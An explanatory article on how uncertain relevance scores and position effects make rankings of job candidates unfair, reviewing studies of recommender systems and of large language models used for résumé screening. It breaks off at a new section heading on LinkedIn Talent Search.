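# How uncertain relevance scores lead to unfair rankings of job candidates and other people

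## How a relevance score becomes a place in a list

Candidate ranking orders people by a number that estimates how well each fits a job, a search query or some other opening. Employers, recruitment agencies and job sites use software for this mostly because they have so many applicants to rank. A corporate job posting often draws more than 200 applications, according to *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025). Colleges and research funders also have large numbers of students and proposals to rank.

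The term "relevance score" comes from the study of search engines, where relevance meant how well a document answered a query. When people are ranked, the score should estimate their merit, which for a job would be something like performance over the following years. Nobody can observe merit at the time of ranking, so every score contains some error. A sorted list doesn't show that error, because it simply places each person above or below every other. Some people are therefore ranked below others without good evidence that they are less suitable, and those ranked below the last place a recruiter reads lose their chance at that job.

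### One applicant, from file to shortlist

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, uses such a system every day. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how it works. Jobindex's database holds more than 180,000 CVs. Suppose one of them belongs to an accountant named Ida.

A company sends Jobindex an advertisement for an accountant. A neural network takes in the text of the advertisement and of Ida's CV and returns one number, the matching score for that pair. (Other systems use a table of features, which are recorded characteristics such as years of experience, degree and listed skills.) Developers trained the network by adjusting it until its scores agreed as well as possible with the outcomes of past cases. At Jobindex, these are cases in which a recruiter suggested a job to a candidate and the candidate replied that the suggestion was good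 or bad.

The software then sorts the CVs by score and shows the recruiter the highest-scoring ones. The first k places in a ranking are called the top k, and the cut-off is the line just below them. If Ida falls just below the cut-off, a recruiter could still find her, since Jobindex recruiters can skip the recommendations and search the database by hand. But they view only about 106 CVs per job on average and contact about 23.

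Her place above the line matters too, because people read lists from the top. On LinkedIn, according to *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), viewers scroll down and can leave at any time, so a low-placed candidate may never appear on the screen. Most of the twelve recruiters whom Fabris and colleagues watched at work also went from top to bottom. The attention a place brings is called its exposure. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) model the exposure of place j as 1/log(1 + j), a formula common in the evaluation of search engines. With logarithms to base 2, exposure is 1 for the first place, 0.63 for the second, 0.50 for the third and 0.36 for the sixth.

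Readers also favour early places simply because they are early, which is called position bias. The best measurement of it in hiring comes from *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025), which analysed an experiment with 106,788 employers in a large online market for remote work. Workers could bid to have an application pinned among the top three. The platform randomly assigned some employers to see the pinned applications on top, without a label, and others to see the ordinary order. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the place. Being on top raised a worker's chance of an interview by 20.3% and raised the chance of being hired by 32.5%, which is about one percentage point. The workers who bid were stronger than average, so the effect may not be the same size for everyone. Across the whole experiment, employers who saw pinned applications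 spent about as much on the people they hired, and rated them about as highly, as employers who did not. This is what one would expect if several applicants near the top would have done the job about equally well.

Fabris and colleagues found the same preference for candidates near the top of a list in a controlled setting. They asked 142 people, recruited online and mostly not professional recruiters, to pick one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. When the candidates were about equally suitable, the lower half of the list got 31% of the picks, compared with the 50% expected if position had no effect. When suitability varied more, the lower half got 18%, but some of that shortfall was justified because suitability had helped to set the order.

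### Where the error comes from

Ida's score can be wrong for largely unrelated reasons. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) lists three.

The training data are a finite sample, so if Jobindex had happened to contact other people in earlier years, the developers would have built a somewhat different model and Ida would have a somewhat different score. This effect is largest for people who resemble few others in the data, such as an accountant who spent ten years as a teacher. Even with the same data, scores also depend on how the developers happen to split the data into training and test portions and on random steps in the training, as Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*.

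The features are noisy as well. Ida may have left a certificate off her CV, mistyped a date, or had a lenient examiner in one course and a harsh one in the next. Test scores and interview ratings would come out differently on another day.

Chance also affects how well people do in a job. Suppose two equally able accountants join different firms, and one gets a patient manager while the other's firm goes through a merger. No model could have predicted that difference from their CVs, so even a perfect model would have some uncertainty.

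The choice of what to predict introduces a further error. Training needs a label, which is a recorded outcome for each past case. No dataset records merit itself, so developers use what the company recorded, such as "was interviewed", "was hired" or "was clicked". Such labels depend partly on who read the application. At the firm studied in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), some recruiters sent a larger share of applicants to interview than others, so the same application could have received a different label from a different recruiter. Jobindex's labels are also incomplete. Of the 1.35 million contacts that Kaya and Bogers counted, 15% brought a positive reply, 14% a negative one and the rest no answer, and Jobindex does not learn whom the companies hired. A positive reply shows that a candidate was interested in a job, but not that she would be good at it.

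Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, suspect that designers adopted relevance as a measure of merit because it was readily available. Engineers developed it to make search results useful to the searcher. Whether it also measures what a job seeker deserves depends on whose benefit one counts. The employer may want someone who will stay for years, while the applicant may want an employer likely to say yes. Balagopalan and colleagues propose that scores should be credible, consistent, stable, comparable between people and available for everyone before anyone uses them to allocate exposure fairly. In their simulations, scores inferred from clicks did not meet the last two criteria.

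More data reduces the error from sampling, and better records reduce the error in the features, but neither fixes a poor label. A model trained on ten times as many interview decisions will predict such decisions more accurately, but it will also reproduce whatever was wrong with them.

After we consider all the evidence, Ida's merit could still take a range of values, some more probable than others. Statisticians call these values and their probabilities the posterior distribution. The score is usually only the centre of that distribution.

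### Noise, bias and two kinds of fairness

Score noise is variation that does not come from a person's merit and has no consistent direction, so it raises one applicant's score and lowers another's. Systematic bias shifts scores the same way every time, as when a model marks down everyone with an employment gap whether or not the gap affects their work. Scoring the same CV repeatedly helps to tell the two apart, because averaging the scores reduces the noise but leaves the bias. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored identical CVs seven times to see how much the scores varied before attributing any difference to a candidate's name.

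However, scoring a CV repeatedly reveals only part of the noise. The error from the training sample is random in the sense that the developer might have drawn another sample, but it is fixed once the company starts using the model. If an employer runs Ida's CV through the finished model a hundred times, her score includes the same unlucky deduction each time, as it would at every other employer using that model. To her, little distinguishes this from bias, except that people who are otherwise like her may have been lucky.

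A similar division runs through ideas of fairness. Group fairness compares totals: whether men and women, for example, get similar shares of the interviews or of the exposure. In US practice the usual yardstick is the four-fifths rule. Regulators generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the most selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method works to a group's disadvantage. It is a rule of thumb and settles nothing by itself, and a smaller gap can count as adverse impact too. Kaya and Bogers used a ratio of this type at Jobindex. The recommended lists on their own were less balanced by gender than the lists recruiters made by hand, and the most balanced came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for themselves. (Recruiters chose for which jobs to do that, so the jobs may differ as well as the method.)

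Individual fairness requires that people who are alike for the purpose at hand be treated alike. A list can be fair to groups without meeting this requirement. In *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023) give the example of a hiring platform that guarantees every skin tone its proportional share of places. Within each group, the platform still sorts by score because that serves the recruiter best. If two people with the same skin tone have slightly different scores, the one with the higher score appears above the other in every search, despite the guarantee.

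If scores are equally noisy in every group, the noise changes the order of individuals but mostly doesn't change the group totals, so an audit of totals can miss it. When scores are noisier for some groups than for others, which researchers call disparate uncertainty, the noise can skew the totals too, even if no group's scores are too low on average.

### The argument for sorting by score

The probability ranking principle is a sound argument for sorting. Under this principle, a search system serves its user best if it lists items from most to least likely to be relevant, using probabilities estimated as accurately as the data allow. For job candidates, this means sorting by expected merit, highest first.

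The proof works by exchange. Give each place a weight for the attention it gets, with no place weighing more than the one above it, and let the employer's utility be the sum over all places of weight times expected merit. Now suppose a list has someone with expected merit $a$ at a higher place and someone with a larger expected merit $b$ at a lower one. Call the weights of the two places $w_{high}$ and $w_{low}$. Swapping the two people changes the total by

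$$(w_{high} - w_{low})(b - a).$$

Neither factor is negative, so the swap never lowers expected utility. Repeating such swaps until nobody is out of order therefore sorts the list without lowering its expected utility at any step. This works from any starting list, so no list has higher expected utility than the sorted one. Mathematicians call this result the rearrangement inequality, and PlanetMath's *proof of rearrangement inequality* uses the same argument.

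The argument holds only if the expected values are right. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% turn out to be relevant. A calibrated predictor can still be useless for ranking, as it would be if it gave every applicant the average rate. The argument also holds only if one person's value does not depend on who else is on the list. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, wrote that the principle's main weakness is that it treats each document separately. An employer filling two posts on a team, for example, may want the second hire to know something the first does not.

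The proof still holds when scores are uncertain, because the employer's expected utility depends only on the mean of each posterior distribution, not its width. But sorting by the mean discards the size of the gap between two scores and how far each score can be trusted, and both matter to the people being ranked. For example, scores of 0.72 and 0.70 produce the same order as scores of 0.95 and 0.20.

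The stakes on the two sides are very uneven. Put a 0.72 and a 0.70 in the first two places. With the exposure weights above, listing them the wrong way round costs the employer 0.37 × 0.02, or about 0.007, which is 0.6% of the utility of the pair. The person in second place gets 37% less exposure than the person in first. Singh and Joachims build a larger example with six applicants for a software job, three men with scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The average gap between the sexes is 0.03. Sorting puts all the men on top, where their places are worth 0.71 on average, and the women's places are worth 0.39. (The paper gives the women's shortfall as 30%, which is roughly the absolute gap; relative to what the men receive it is 45%.)

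Tuning cannot remove the jump in rank that a small change in score can cause. Devic and colleagues proved that if a method always returns the same order for the same predictions, and that order changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly, then the method must return one order for all predictions. With two people, a method that can put either one first must have a point where they change places, and near that point a tiny change in a score moves someone a whole place. Randomizing the order avoids the jump, as in Thompson sampling ranking, which draws one possible merit for each person from the posterior distribution and sorts people by the draws.

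### Two worked examples

Ida has a score of 0.70 and another accountant, Jonas, has 0.72. Each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the recruiter knows nothing else about either of them. The error in the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071. The gap of 0.02 is 0.28 standard deviations, and a normal variable falls more than 0.28 standard deviations below its mean about 39% of the time. So Ida has about a 39% chance of being the better candidate, but a list sorted by score always puts Jonas first.

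| Gap between the scores | Chance that the order is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% |
| 0.02 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 24% |
| 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 0.2% |

The 39% assumes that the errors in Ida's and Jonas's scores are independent. If both took the same generously graded course, part of the error is common to both and cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the chance of a wrong order drops to 34%. Knowing that most accountants in the pool are much alike moves the chance closer to 50%, because an unusual score is then more likely to be due to luck.

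The second example adds a cut-off, with the employer shortlisting the top 5% of applicants by score. Merit in the applicant pool is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is merit plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. This is a good scoring system, with a correlation of 0.89 between score and merit. Scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), about 1.12, so the cut-off is 1.645 × 1.12, or about 1.84.

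An applicant with a merit of 2.0 is in the true top 2.3%, so she belongs on a shortlist of the best 5%. She misses it if the noise in her score is below −0.16, which happens about 37% of the time. An applicant with a merit of 1.5 is in the true top 6.7% and doesn't belong on the shortlist, but gets on it about 25% of the time. In a pool of 1,000 people, the shortlist has 50 places, and on average about 31 go to people who are truly among the best 50. Halving the noise would cut the first applicant's risk of being left off from 37% to about 11%.

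The evidence for ranking one applicant above another is weakest at the cut-off. If one applicant scored 1.85 and another scored 1.83, and the cut-off falls between them, the recruiter reads only the first applicant's file. Given those scores and the spread of merit in the pool, there is a 49% chance that the unread applicant is better.

### What makes a position unjustified

In the simplest sense, a position is unjustified if it is below that of someone with less merit. Singh and colleagues start from the principle that a person with no stronger claim should not get more, and add that the size of the difference in merit does not matter. An employer may learn how its hires turned out, but it seldom learns anything about the people it passed over, so one can usually estimate how often positions are unjustified, as in the shortlist above, but not identify the people affected.

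A position can also be unjustified because the evidence is too weak to support ranking one person above another. Singh and colleagues argue that if two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, it would be highly unfair always to rank the first one higher, because the grades leave so much uncertainty about who is better. This unfairness can be identified when the ranking is made, and it remains even if the applicant with the 3.9 turns out to be the stronger worker.

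Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, looked for clear separations between candidates' scores on a widely used hiring platform. For each real job listing, they assumed a pool of 1,000 candidates and a recruiter who sees 50. They rescored every candidate many times with random features masked, then used the spread of scores to simulate the ranks each candidate might have had. Most candidates' ranges overlapped too much to distinguish them, though clusters of strong candidates did emerge at the top. Ordering people by their average simulated rank also selected mostly different people from ordering them by the single score. Across the sixteen listings reported, the median overlap between the two selections (shared names divided by all names on either list) was about 0.15, or 13 shared names if both lists hold 50. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because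 masking features measures how much a score depends on them, which may be more or less than its error about merit. The researchers had no true outcomes to check against.

A position is also unjustified if something irrelevant to the job has changed it. Fabris and colleagues wrote equally suitable profiles but replaced the usual terms in those of recent migrants with close synonyms, such as "line operator" for "factory operative". Raters who could see neither names nor employers gave these profiles 3.04 out of 5 on average, against 3.28 for long-term residents of the same non-European descent. Ranking people by those ratings places some lower because of their vocabulary. In the later shortlisting test, participants chose the recent migrants 12% of the time and the long-term residents 18%, but they could also see foreign employers and universities, so the wording cannot account for the whole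 difference.

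## Résumé screening by large language models

Software that scores applicants can give the same person different scores when nothing about the person has changed. Researchers test for this by altering something irrelevant, such as the file format of a résumé or the order of the applications, and measuring how much the result changes. They don't need to know an applicant's true merit, because if a system gives the same qualifications a 55 and then a 78, at least one of the scores is wrong.

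Most of the recent tests involve large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To screen applicants with one, an employer writes a prompt containing the job description, one or more résumés and some instructions, and asks for a verdict, a score or a ranking. The 2026 experiments on these models were laboratory studies, mostly with invented résumés. None of them tested an employer's own system, which might tidy up the files first, apply extra rules or leave the decision to a recruiter.

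### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

An earlier kind of tool predicted applicants' personalities from what they had written. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) audited two such products, Humantic AI and Crystal, between November 2020 and September 2021. Both scored people on Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness (DiSC). Humantic AI also scored the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied much more. An employer could describe an ideal candidate, and the software would rank applicants by how well they matched.

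The researchers collected 89 résumés and 92 LinkedIn profiles from 94 volunteers. They ran the same people through each product twice with one thing changed, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A rank correlation of 1 means both runs put people in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. A standard textbook on psychological testing gives 0.90 as the bare minimum for a test used to make decisions about individuals.

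| What changed between the two runs | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Same résumé scored about a month later | identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

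Each range runs from the least stable trait to the most stable. Some of the differences in scores may be legitimate, since people update their LinkedIn profiles and leave things off their résumés. But both vendors let customers compare candidates whose scores came from different sources. Comparing file formats is a cleaner test because a PDF and a plain-text copy of one résumé contain the same words. Crystal scored the PDFs about four months before the plain text, so a software update could have caused some of the difference, although its plain-text scores did not change over a month.

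Humantic AI's trouble with LinkedIn addresses arose because the software permanently linked any email address and LinkedIn address that appeared in the same document. From then on, it returned the same personality for any document with that email address, even one that was otherwise blank. One volunteer had listed references, and the software linked a referee's email address to the volunteer's LinkedIn profile.

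Crystal's scores for Steadiness and Conscientiousness fell into clusters with gaps between them, so a small change in the input could move someone from one cluster to another. But the typical scores hardly changed. The median was 5 for Dominance and 10 for Influence in every run, so an audit that compared only averages would have found nothing wrong.

The audit is limited evidence about hiring. The volunteers were 26 years old on average, and Rhea and colleagues tested the personality scores but not the "match" scores that employers would have used to rank people. They also did not know who got a job. They concluded that neither product could be a valid test, because a measurement must be repeatable to be accurate.

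Both companies have since changed what they sell. In April 2024, Humantic AI's *Get instant DISC profile of the candidate* still offered recruiters a personality assessment of all their candidates, "not just the final 2%". By November 2026, Humantic AI was selling profiles of potential buyers to technology sales teams, and none of its eight products was for hiring. Crystal still serves employers, but according to its *Hiring dashboard*, candidates now complete an assessment themselves and the employer gets an interview guide. Crystal advertises "insights, not scores". The audit may be unrelated to either change.

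### Pairs in which one résumé is better

A stable score can still be wrong, so researchers also want to know whether a model recognises the better candidate. This is hard to test with real applicants because nobody knows their true merit. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead constructed résumés with a known order. They collected 186 job advertisements and had language models write a résumé for each that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added one, two or three preferred ones to make a stronger version. A screener should choose the stronger résumé because it has all the qualifications of the weaker one and at least one more.

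The researchers gave such pairs to nine models, in random order, and let the models abstain. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording one résumé and adding signs of a different race or gender, such as a name or a membership. The right answer for these pairs was to abstain. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The first two columns average results from two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini, and the last column is for software engineering jobs.

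| Model | Better by one qualification | Better by three | Equally qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 77 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 82 | 96 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78 | 98 | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 92 | 72 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70 | 93 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 | 97 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 98 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 99 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90 | 99 | 95 |

The columns need to be read together, because a model that always abstained would score 100 in the last one. Llama 3.3 70B scored very well with equal candidates, but it also abstained in about half of the cases in which one candidate was better by a single qualification. Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite fault and almost always named a winner. Newer and larger models did better on both tests, and models released since then may do better still.

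For the median model, 93% of the failures to pick the better résumé were abstentions, and the rest were choices of the weaker one. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker résumé in 65% of its failures. The distinction matters to applicants because an abstention can send both résumés to a recruiter, while a wrong choice may keep the recruiter from seeing the better one.

Castleman and colleagues suspect that models choose between equally qualified candidates because developers train them to answer questions decisively. Some of the models' written explanations fit this. A model would note that two candidates had the same qualifications and then choose one for "better formatting", when the formatting was much the same. The models also abstained less often when an award or a membership stated the candidates' race or gender than when only a name hinted at it. When race or gender was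 stated, they wrongly favoured White men in 14% of the equal pairs and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average. This is a systematic bias, not just noise, against the group that many earlier audits found to be favoured.

The models did worse on pairs built from anonymised real résumés posted on Reddit than on these pairs. The share of correct choices between unequal candidates fell by nine percentage points on average, and from 94% to 87% for GPT-5. The method also can't test the most common problem in hiring, where one applicant has, say, a certificate and another has two more years of experience, because there is no known right answer.

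How an employer asks the question also affects whether a model's answer reflects a difference between résumés. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) made 15 versions of a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, 210 in all, by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. Fifteen specialists checked pairs of these résumés, and their agreement with the intended order averaged 81%, so the order was not obvious to everyone. Four open-weight models, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, then assessed every résumé 20 times.

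Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications best, followed by grades from 1 to 5 and then yes-or-no answers. On the 0-to-100 scale, MiniMax-M3 gave one software developer's résumé an average of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. When the researchers asked for a yes or no, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version every time, so an employer would have seen no difference between a developer who met the requirements and one who lacked three of them.

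### Rewriting a résumé without changing its facts

Two people with the same career can describe it very differently. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) measured how much such differences matter for six small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and Xiao used a US government database of occupations to invent 102 applicants for 17 jobs, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified applicants per job. For each applicant they produced a résumé in bullet points and four rewrites: one with padding, one in paragraphs, one in the polished tone of AI-written text, and one imitating the jumble that software can produce when it extracts text from a file. A program then checked that each résumé kept the required facts and added no new skills, and 505 of the 510 passed.

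Each model scored every résumé separately. The researchers used these scores to see which applicant in each pair came out ahead, then checked whether the answer changed after a rewrite. It changed in 28.5% of cases for the most stable model and 45.6% for the least stable.

Not all of these flips were full reversals. Equal scores count as a separate outcome, so a tie that turns into a narrow lead is also a flip. Chen and Xiao also report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1. If every flip had been a reversal, a flip rate of 28.5% would give a tau of about 1 − 2 × 0.285, or 0.43. The model's measured tau was 0.76, which suggests that many of the flips were ties that formed or broke. For an applicant near a cut-off, though, a broken tie can matter as much as a reversal.

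Llama 3.1 8B recognised the better applicant in 78% of pairs, more often than any other model, but still changed 29.6% of its decisions when the text was rewritten. Putting the prompt into the format used in the model's training had raised its accuracy from 62%, but had reduced the share of changed decisions only from 35.7%. Two programs that count matching keywords changed only 4% and 5% of their decisions, mainly because the rewrites kept most of the keywords, but they put the better applicant ahead less than half the time. A changed decision can also be an improvement, since a rewrite can correct a wrong order.

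Chen and Xiao broke the flips down by type of rewrite for one model, Qwen2.5 7B. The jumbled layout caused flips in 47% of cases, AI polish in 40%, paragraph format in 38% and padding in 25%. They treat this order as an illustration only, because the model was barely better than keyword matching at recognising good applicants.

Nobody has fully explained this sensitivity, but it arises partly because a language model calculates its answer from the exact sequence of words and symbols in the prompt. No separate step extracts the facts and scores only those, and ordinary training doesn't force two descriptions of the same career to get the same score. A jumbled layout probably makes the problem worse by separating the evidence for a skill from the job it belongs to.

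Changing a surname can have a similar effect. Roy and colleagues gave their résumés Indian surnames, some associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and others not. They found no significant difference between the two sets, but individual scores sometimes changed a lot with the surname. GPT-OSS-120B scored a résumé with two qualifications removed at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy, though the complete résumé had received the same score under both names. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one surgeon's résumé 30 or 70 depending on the surname, and Nemotron-3-Ultra had a 23-point gap that favoured the disadvantaged group. The researchers picked out these cases afterwards, so they are extremes.

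Résumé style is less random in real hiring than in an experiment, because some applicants can pay for help with writing or have a friend who knows which templates work. If a model rewards their style, its errors will keep favouring the same people.

### The order of the résumés

An employer can also put several résumés into one prompt and ask which is best. This introduces an effect that scoring them separately avoids. Roy and colleagues showed each of their four models pairs of résumés in both orders. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, by 45% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's case and 58% in Nemotron-3-Ultra's. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. (The researchers conclude that the weaker résumé was then the more likely choice. But the models could also declare a tie, so this holds only if ties were rare.)

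The same thing happened with longer lists, when the researchers gave the models groups of four résumés in all 24 possible orders and asked for the best. The strongest résumé was the most likely choice overall, but its chances were highest when it came last and fell the nearer it was to the top. People reading a list instead favor items near the top, as the experiments of Fabris and colleagues and of Filippas and colleagues showed. An employer that feeds a model its applications in order of arrival may therefore give a small advantage to whoever applied last.

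The cause is not certain. Most language models process a prompt from beginning to end, so the calculations for the second résumé can draw on the first, but not the reverse. The two positions are therefore not equivalent, whatever the résumés contain. This doesn't explain why the later résumé has the advantage, and other models or prompts might favour the earlier one.

Scoring résumés one at a time and ranking them in a single prompt produce different kinds of error. If a model scores Ida's résumé alone, her score depends on her résumé, the job and the instructions, so it doesn't change if Jonas applies or withdraws. Sorting by these scores also always gives a consistent list, because if Ida scores higher than Jonas and Jonas scores higher than a third person, Ida also scores higher than the third person. Chen and Xiao scored each résumé separately so that any flip they saw had to come from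 the rewriting, not from the order of résumés in a prompt.

When candidates are scored separately, many scores are nearly equal, so small changes in score can change the order. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, when they ranked 100 invented candidates for five jobs and added details such as age or place of residence. The scores and shortlists stayed within the limits the researchers had set, but the average change in rank was borderline.

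Ranking applicants in one prompt lets the model compare two similar résumés directly, which may reveal a difference that rounded scores would hide. But Ida's result then depends on who else is in the prompt and where her résumé appears in it. With hundreds of applicants, the employer also has to divide them into batches, so her result depends on how strong the others in her batch are.

Comparing applicants two at a time avoids large batches but can produce circles, in which the model puts Ida above Jonas, Jonas above a third applicant and the third applicant above Ida. Castleman and colleagues argue that a model that passes their test on pairs will give a coherent overall ranking. This is true when each résumé contains everything the next one does and more. The test doesn't cover applicants with different strengths, so a model could pass it and still rank them in a circle. Sorting 1,000 applicants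 by comparison also takes around 9,000 prompts, whereas scoring them takes 1,000.

### Disagreement between models

Changing the model can change the result as well, even with the same résumé and prompt. For *AutoScreen-FW*, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) collected 1,655 résumés from a Japanese website for job-hunting students. Japanese employers often hire graduates for their potential, and these résumés consist mostly of answers to open questions, such as what the student had been most committed to at university. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3, rated each résumé as high or low quality using the same instructions and criteria. The three models disagreed on 39% of the résumés.

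When three models choose between two verdicts and don't all agree, one model differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs disagree. The models split on 39% of the résumés, so the average pair disagreed on two thirds of that, or 26%. If each model had decided by coin toss, the average pair would have disagreed on 50%.

The disagreement partly reflects how strict the models were. GPT-5.1 gave the highest average scores for content, structure and language, while GPT-5.2 and o3 were harsher. Two models can rank the candidates in the same order and still set different cutoffs between good and bad. The split verdicts don't show how much of the 39% comes from strictness and how much from disagreement about who is better.

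Xu and colleagues had no verdicts from recruiters, so they used the three sets of verdicts as answer keys to test smaller models. For the same work, GPT-5 mini scored 69% against GPT-5.2's verdicts, 74% against o3's and 84% against GPT-5.1's. Testing a screening tool against another model measures how often the two agree, which may have little to do with who would make a good employee.

People also disagree about applicants, which gives some context for the 26%. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) had three people judge how well invented freelancers fitted 80 project descriptions. On average, two of the judges disagreed about whether a freelancer was relevant in 19% of cases, and a language model disagreed with a human judge in 15%. The tasks are too different for a close comparison,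 and 80 cases are few, but some disagreement seems inherent in judging whether someone suits a job. When two recruiters read the same file differently, the applicant still has a chance with the second one, but an employer that uses one model for every application removes that chance.

The same score can mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated the résumés each model would shortlist from those it would reject. That score was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 65 would therefore correspond to shortlisting by the first two models and rejection by the other two.

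Some models' scores did not match their own verdicts well. Balanced accuracy measures this match by averaging the share of shortlisted résumés that score above the cutoff and the share of rejected résumés that score below it, so guessing gives 50%. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached 98.7%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 78.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may therefore pass or reject the same applicant depending on whether the employer asks for a score or a yes-or-no verdict.

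### Averaging, calibrating and abstaining

The obvious remedy for order effects is to run the prompt in every order and average the results, which takes two prompts for two résumés. The final choice may still be no more accurate than if the order were random. Suppose a model must name a winner and picks the stronger résumé 45% of the time when it comes first and 75% of the time when it comes second. With a random order, it is right 60% of the time. If the employer instead runs both orders and accepts a winner only when the same résumé wins twice, the two answers must conflict in at least 30% of pairs, the gap between 45% and 75%. If the employer breaks those ties by tossing a coin, the final choice is again right exactly 60% of the time.

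Averaging over both orders of a pair prevents an applicant from losing because of where her résumé appears in the prompt, and it shows the employer which pairs the model cannot separate, but it does not help the model find the better candidate. For lists, averaging over many orders can also improve accuracy, because it combines more answers and some of their errors cancel out. Running every order soon becomes impossible, since four résumés have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list so that each résumé appears once in each position takes only four prompts for four résumés and ten for ten.

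Averaging repeated runs does not remove the effect of a résumé's presentation, because every run contains the same wording. An employer could convert all files to one layout before scoring, which should at least remove the damage from bad text extraction. A more thorough approach is to have the software list each applicant's qualifications and then calculate the score by a fixed rule. A program like this never changed a decision in Chen and Xiao's test, but only because they had built the résumés so that it could find every fact by matching phrases.

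With real résumé text, a model would have to identify which qualifications are present, and some models do this poorly. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications and asked whether each one was present, MiniMax-M3 noticed the missing evidence in 26% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 87%. The fixed rule would carry any such mistake into the score, but an applicant or a recruiter could see the mistake and correct it, which is difficult when the only output is a number such as 72.

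Employers could also calibrate a model's scores on their own jobs. Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot study for each type of job. This is sensible where a fixed pass mark decides who goes through, because the right pass mark varied by 20 points between models. But adjusting the scale does not change the order of the applicants, so an employer that interviews the 20 highest scorers will see the same 20 people with or without calibration.

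A pilot also needs a standard for calibrating the cut-offs. The cut-offs above came from each model's own verdicts, and MiniMax-M3 passed a developer who lacked three of the required skills. Recruiters' judgements would be a better standard, though the judges in the study by Jouanneau and colleagues disagreed about a fifth of the time. Small pilots also give imprecise estimates. If a model agrees with the recruiters on 40 of 50 résumés, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

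Abstaining deals most directly with the lack of evidence, because the employer doesn't have to rank people whom the model cannot tell apart. Castleman and colleagues argue that hiring models should tend to abstain, since a recruiter can look again at a pair without a winner. Whether this works depends on the model. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in at least 95% of the equal pairs for software jobs and still found the better résumé in most of the unequal ones. The smallest model abstained in only 18% of the equal pairs, so letting it abstain did little to protect applicants.

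Employers also have to settle ties. If an employer can interview five applicants but the model cannot separate those in fifth to twelfth place, a recruiter has to read all eight files or draw lots. Ties are more common when the material is less tidy. On pairs built from real résumés, GPT-5 abstained in 13% of the cases in which one candidate was better, and Llama 3.3 70B abstained in 57%. An employer would have to make those comparisons by hand.

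## LinkedIn Talent Search

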